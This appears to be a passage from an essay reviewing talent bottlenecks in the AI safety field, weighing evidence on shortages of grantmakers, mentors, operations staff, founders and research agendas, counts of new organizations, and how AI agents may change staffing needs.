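Aaron Scher sorted the possible cases by how much money and how many strong applicants there are, and asked what grantmakers should do in each.

| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| Many strong applicants | Choose carefully among them; this takes some grantmakers, but perhaps not many | Lower the bar and screen out harmful projects |
| Few strong applicants | Raise money, or work on the shortage of applicants | Create projects, or stop hiring grantmakers and move to other work |

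Scher placed the field in the bottom right cell, but Jay K replied that it might be in the top right. On that view, good projects are waiting, and the burden of handling each grant holds them back. Legal risk and administration grow with the number of grants, whatever their size, and many donors attach conditions about overheads, purpose or reputation.

The two readings have opposite implications for founders. The field lacks good applicants in the bottom right cell but has enough in the top right. Muehlhauser's own post fits Scher's reading better, because he moved staff towards headhunting after failing to get good applications for many important projects. Applicants whom funders have kept waiting would probably find Jay K's reading more convincing.

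Coefficient Giving's hiring is mixed evidence for a shortage. Muehlhauser wrote that it had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. Weeks later, according to a rejection letter that an applicant posted under his post, Coefficient Giving said it had received more than 1,500 applications for these jobs, which included some in biosecurity. Asked why he didn't make an offer to the runner-up, Muehlhauser said that his team has a high bar and that managers' time is scarce too. He said he had successfully hired people straight from university, but could take on only a limited number before he needed more experienced managers.

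One commenter replied to Muehlhauser that scarce managers were a poor reason to leave millions of dollars unspent, and another that he should hire more managers. If Muehlhauser is right about his own team, the shortage of grantmakers is partly a shortage of people who can manage them. He has money, applicants and important work, but lacks someone to supervise beginners, much like a research group with one overloaded founder.

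### Senior researchers

In John Teichman's 23 interviews for MATS Research, hiring managers, research leads and funders described a lack of senior people to supervise newcomers. Even an organization with money to hire can't grow quickly, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well.

A recommendation from someone the organization trusts is more valuable than a candidate's papers. Managers want to know how a candidate works without close supervision, and some thought a three-month fellowship was too short to show it. They found ordinary academic references almost useless because professors praise all their students.

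Teichman called the results impressions and didn't measure anything. MATS trains the kind of researchers the interviewees hire, and it depends on donations from funders who want to know what the field needs. Still, the interviewees said they couldn't absorb many of the junior people such programmes produce, a complaint that doesn't favour MATS.

A shortage of supervisors limits new organizations as well as existing ones. If the field has 60 senior researchers who can each supervise four people, it has places for 240. If one of them leaves to found an organization and supervises four people there, the total is still 240. It rises only if the founder was not supervising anyone before, or can supervise more people in the new organization.

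In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn agreed that mentorship was "a huge bottleneck", but argued that many capable mentors had well-paid jobs at large AI developers, where they saw little reason to train newcomers. He also thought some fairly junior people would make good mentors because they had managed people elsewhere or had good research instincts. In his view, new organizations would give both groups a chance to mentor.

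The MATS interviews partly support him. Some large organizations had people who could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring. Senior researchers from those organizations would add the most to the field's growth as founders. A founder from a small nonprofit where everyone already supervises somebody may add nothing for several years.

It is harder to say whether juniors can supervise well. If Hobbhahn is right, the field can produce supervisors fairly quickly by letting people practise, as Redwood does with its MATS fellows. But judging research takes longer to learn than the rest of supervision, and beginners who supervise other beginners get little help learning it.

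### Generalists and heads of operations

The field trains many more researchers than managers. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to complete research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Few similar programmes exist for people who want to run programmes, recruit staff or manage an office. A talented organizer without a research background is unlikely to get into a research fellowship and tends to find a first job through personal connections.

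The review's author had recently made this move. After organizing effective altruism groups, she spent six months on a full-time fellowship in the San Francisco Bay Area, learning how the field works with a mentor. She couldn't imagine making the move from outside the field without a similar opportunity.

Her experience suggests that the shortage of junior generalists might be fairly easy to fix. If most applicants mainly lack knowledge of the field, a few more programmes could teach them within a year. Training senior heads of operations would take much longer.

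According to the review, the field can grow only if people found new organizations or expand existing ones, and both require leaders and operations staff. More managers would help with both, while more founders would help only with the first. This is a reason to think a shortage of managers is more likely than a shortage of founders to limit growth.

### Ideas

Some people think the field lacks good research agendas, and that founders would appear if there were more good agendas. On this view, a founder without an agenda adds another group that duplicates existing work, and the extra money and staff produce little.

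Kidd thinks existing agendas could absorb many more people. He argued in *AI safety undervalues founders* that even if ideas were the limit, the field should make many bets, because most smart people work outside it and some of them would bring new ideas. He suggested prizes for ideas, residencies for people developing an agenda, and more programmes that fund neglected approaches. These would need organizers, but few would need a founder who could build a large research group.

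Hobbhahn accepted as "technically true" that there were few organizations because there were few agendas, but he thought this explanation was circular. People learn to develop agendas by leading research, and those who have learned it at an established organization usually stay there or go to a large developer. If nobody else could found organizations, there would be few new ones, and few places for others to learn.

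Applying the test would mean giving the field one more good agenda and seeing whether anybody could pursue it. Coefficient Giving's $160 million for Resolution suggests that a strong agenda with a respected leader now gets money easily. But such agendas came with experienced researchers, and an idea without a leader is worth much less. The interviewees who told Teichman they mostly wanted people to carry out existing agendas also expected this to change. Most of the technical organizations thought Connectors, who come up with new directions, would become more valuable within two years.

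### What anyone has counted

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws on about three years of published posts on hiring in the field. Its author reported that she had "not found any solid evidence" of too few founders, only anecdotes and reasoning from vague information. She knew of no incubator that had published anything about a lack of promising founders. She guessed that the field could use more founders, but said it might instead have enough potential founders and too little support for them.

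That is not evidence of a good supply either. Nobody has collected the data that would show a shortage, and she pointed out that outsiders can miss one because a researcher may take over out of duty when an organization can't find a new leader. She had heard of a few organizations that had spent a long time looking for a leader. She also described a circular problem for founders who are not researchers. Incubators and funders want credible applicants, but people usually earn credibility in the field through research programmes that would have rejected these founders.

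The review has its own weaknesses. Its author had been in the field for four months, and she warned that much of her material came from a few sources, mainly Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, Kidd and MATS. These sources are among those that have argued most publicly that founders or grantmakers are scarce. If they had good data on founders, she would probably have found it, so her failure to find any is some evidence that they have none.

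She estimated that a few tens of AI safety organizations start each year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few do much good. McAleese's list of technical organizations gives a rough check on the first number. The table counts its entries by the founding year he gives, with one duplicate removed. The third column leaves out university groups, government bodies, teams inside large companies and a researcher who works alone, though some of these exclusions are debatable.

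| Year | Technical groups founded | Of which independent organizations | Closed by September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | About 6 | 0 |
| 2022 | 14 | About 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | About 8 | 0 |
| 2024 | 15 | About 13 | 0 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | About 4 | 0 |

His separate list of policy and advocacy groups adds about ten for 2024, bringing that year's total to about 25, which matches the review's guess. The number of independent research organizations founded each year seems to have risen, but the numbers are too small to estimate how fast.

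The column for closures is much less reliable. McAleese compiled his list in 2025 by searching for organizations, so he could easily have missed a group that started in 2022 and disappeared a year later. He lists only three closures, all in 2024. They are a New York University research group founded in 2022, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The last of these stopped technical research but didn't close, and McAleese also lists it among the advocacy groups. Since he finished, Timaeus has moved its leaders to Resolution, which isn't a failure but doesn't fully count as survival.

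There is no trustworthy figure for how many alignment organizations fail. If the true rate were as low as his list implies, it would suggest that funders were too cautious, backing only safe founders. If half of new organizations failed within two years, as some people would expect from their experience of startups, the field might need better founders more than additional ones.

McAleese also estimated that the number of technical organizations grew by 24% a year, slightly faster than their staff. This may be only weak evidence against a shortage of founders. If founders were scarce and money plentiful, the field should have a few organizations that keep getting bigger. But his table gives only each organization's current headcount, so he probably couldn't measure how much existing organizations had grown.

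MATS's figures on its own alumni are a better sign of supply. According to the review, MATS reports that 10% of those who took part before 2025 have founded an AI safety organization. If the 2,000 or more people completing fellowships in 2026 founded organizations at the same rate, there would be at least 200 new founders, far more than the field has seen in any year. The real number will be much lower, because most programmes are less selective than MATS and their participants have had less time to found anything. Even a tenth of that number would be 20 founders, about enough for the current rate of founding if each organization had one. The 10% figure doesn't show how many of the alumni were good founders, or how many founded a research group.

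### Whether more organizations should be the aim

#### Founding or joining

Hobbhahn wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that it is normally much smarter to join an existing organization, learn from its people and help it grow. He thought AI safety was an exception because existing groups were growing too slowly for the size of the problem. But nearly everyone who can found an organization could also be a senior manager in one, and some readers of his post thought most of them would achieve more in that role.

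A manager's value depends on what the organization lacks. If a group of 30 has money and good applicants but nobody to supervise them, adding one research manager lets the group hire four people almost at once, and those four get its security, computing power and advisers from the first day. A founder who starts alone may need a year to hire the same number. Founding a new organization is better if the founder's agenda doesn't fit any existing one, or if the organizations that need managers won't let a newcomer build a team.

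Hobbhahn wrote his post in 2023, when the largest independent groups were small and funding was uncertain. In 2026 Coefficient Giving is asking its strongest grantees for bigger plans, so the same person can now find well-funded teams to manage. That makes joining an existing group more attractive than it was then.

Some people told Hobbhahn that the number of researchers hardly matters because a few exceptional ones, who already have jobs, will produce nearly all the useful results. He answered that nobody can tell in advance who those people will be, and that even the best researchers do more with a team. He also noted that the same argument would apply to a field of 10,000 people, so it could justify stopping growth at any size. His first point is the strongest, but it supports giving more people a chance to do research, which existing organizations could also provide.

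#### Quality

A memo that circulated in 2022 argued against turning AI safety into a mass movement because this would dilute its quality. Kidd wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* that he didn't really understand this worry. He argued that funders and advanced training programmes can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that as a last resort funders could slow growth by making fewer grants. He thought total impact would rise even if average quality fell.

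His arithmetic works if research results add up. A field that doubles in size while its average quality falls by 30% produces 40% more in total, and it produces less only if average quality falls by more than half. But a hundred mediocre papers can't replace one that finds the right approach, and somebody has to read them all to find the good one.

Habryka replied that the standards wouldn't hold. He argued that people whom the field attracts and then rejects will think they deserve money or a job, and that some of them will try to change how the field judges people. He compared this with elite universities, where he thinks newcomers have pressed for lower admission standards and easier grading. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards, though he acknowledged that it might come with time.

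Their argument is about the whole field, but it also applies to founders. Each organization sets its own hiring standard, so 20 new founders would mean 20 more people deciding who counts as a good researcher. If their judgement is as good as that of Redwood's or METR's leaders, the field gains. Otherwise, the damage Habryka fears could come from the founders as much as from the applicants. An existing organization runs a similar risk if it grows faster than its senior staff can handle, as Redwood found.

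#### AI agents

AI agents may reduce the number of people an organization has to manage. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research in late 2025 that their way of working had "completely changed" over three years, and that agents now built whole software features on their own. Organizations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees at those companies expected AI to take over AI research entirely within a year or two.

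This could remove much of the difficulty for founders. If agents let five researchers do the work of 15, the founder in the earlier timetable would again have 28 hours a week for their own research, instead of 18. There would also be fewer people to hire, fewer managers to train and fewer problems between colleagues. In the earlier group of 1,000 people, some of the 90 who can set an agenda but can't run an organization might manage a group of three well enough without an operator.

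But someone has to check the agents' work. The interviewees found that senior engineers noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and had to rewrite it later. Research results are harder to judge than code, and an agent that can run 50 experiments overnight produces 50 results to check in the morning. If checking takes most of a senior researcher's day, senior researchers will become scarcer than they are now.

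Agents could also make a good agenda more valuable, because a small team could pursue it much faster. A team with a poor agenda could waste a lot of computing power before anyone noticed. Funders would then give more weight to a founder's research judgement and less to whether the founder had ever managed 15 people. Agents also cost money to run, so a group of three could need the budget of a group of 20. Money would then be the limit again for anyone whose agenda the largest funders don't like.
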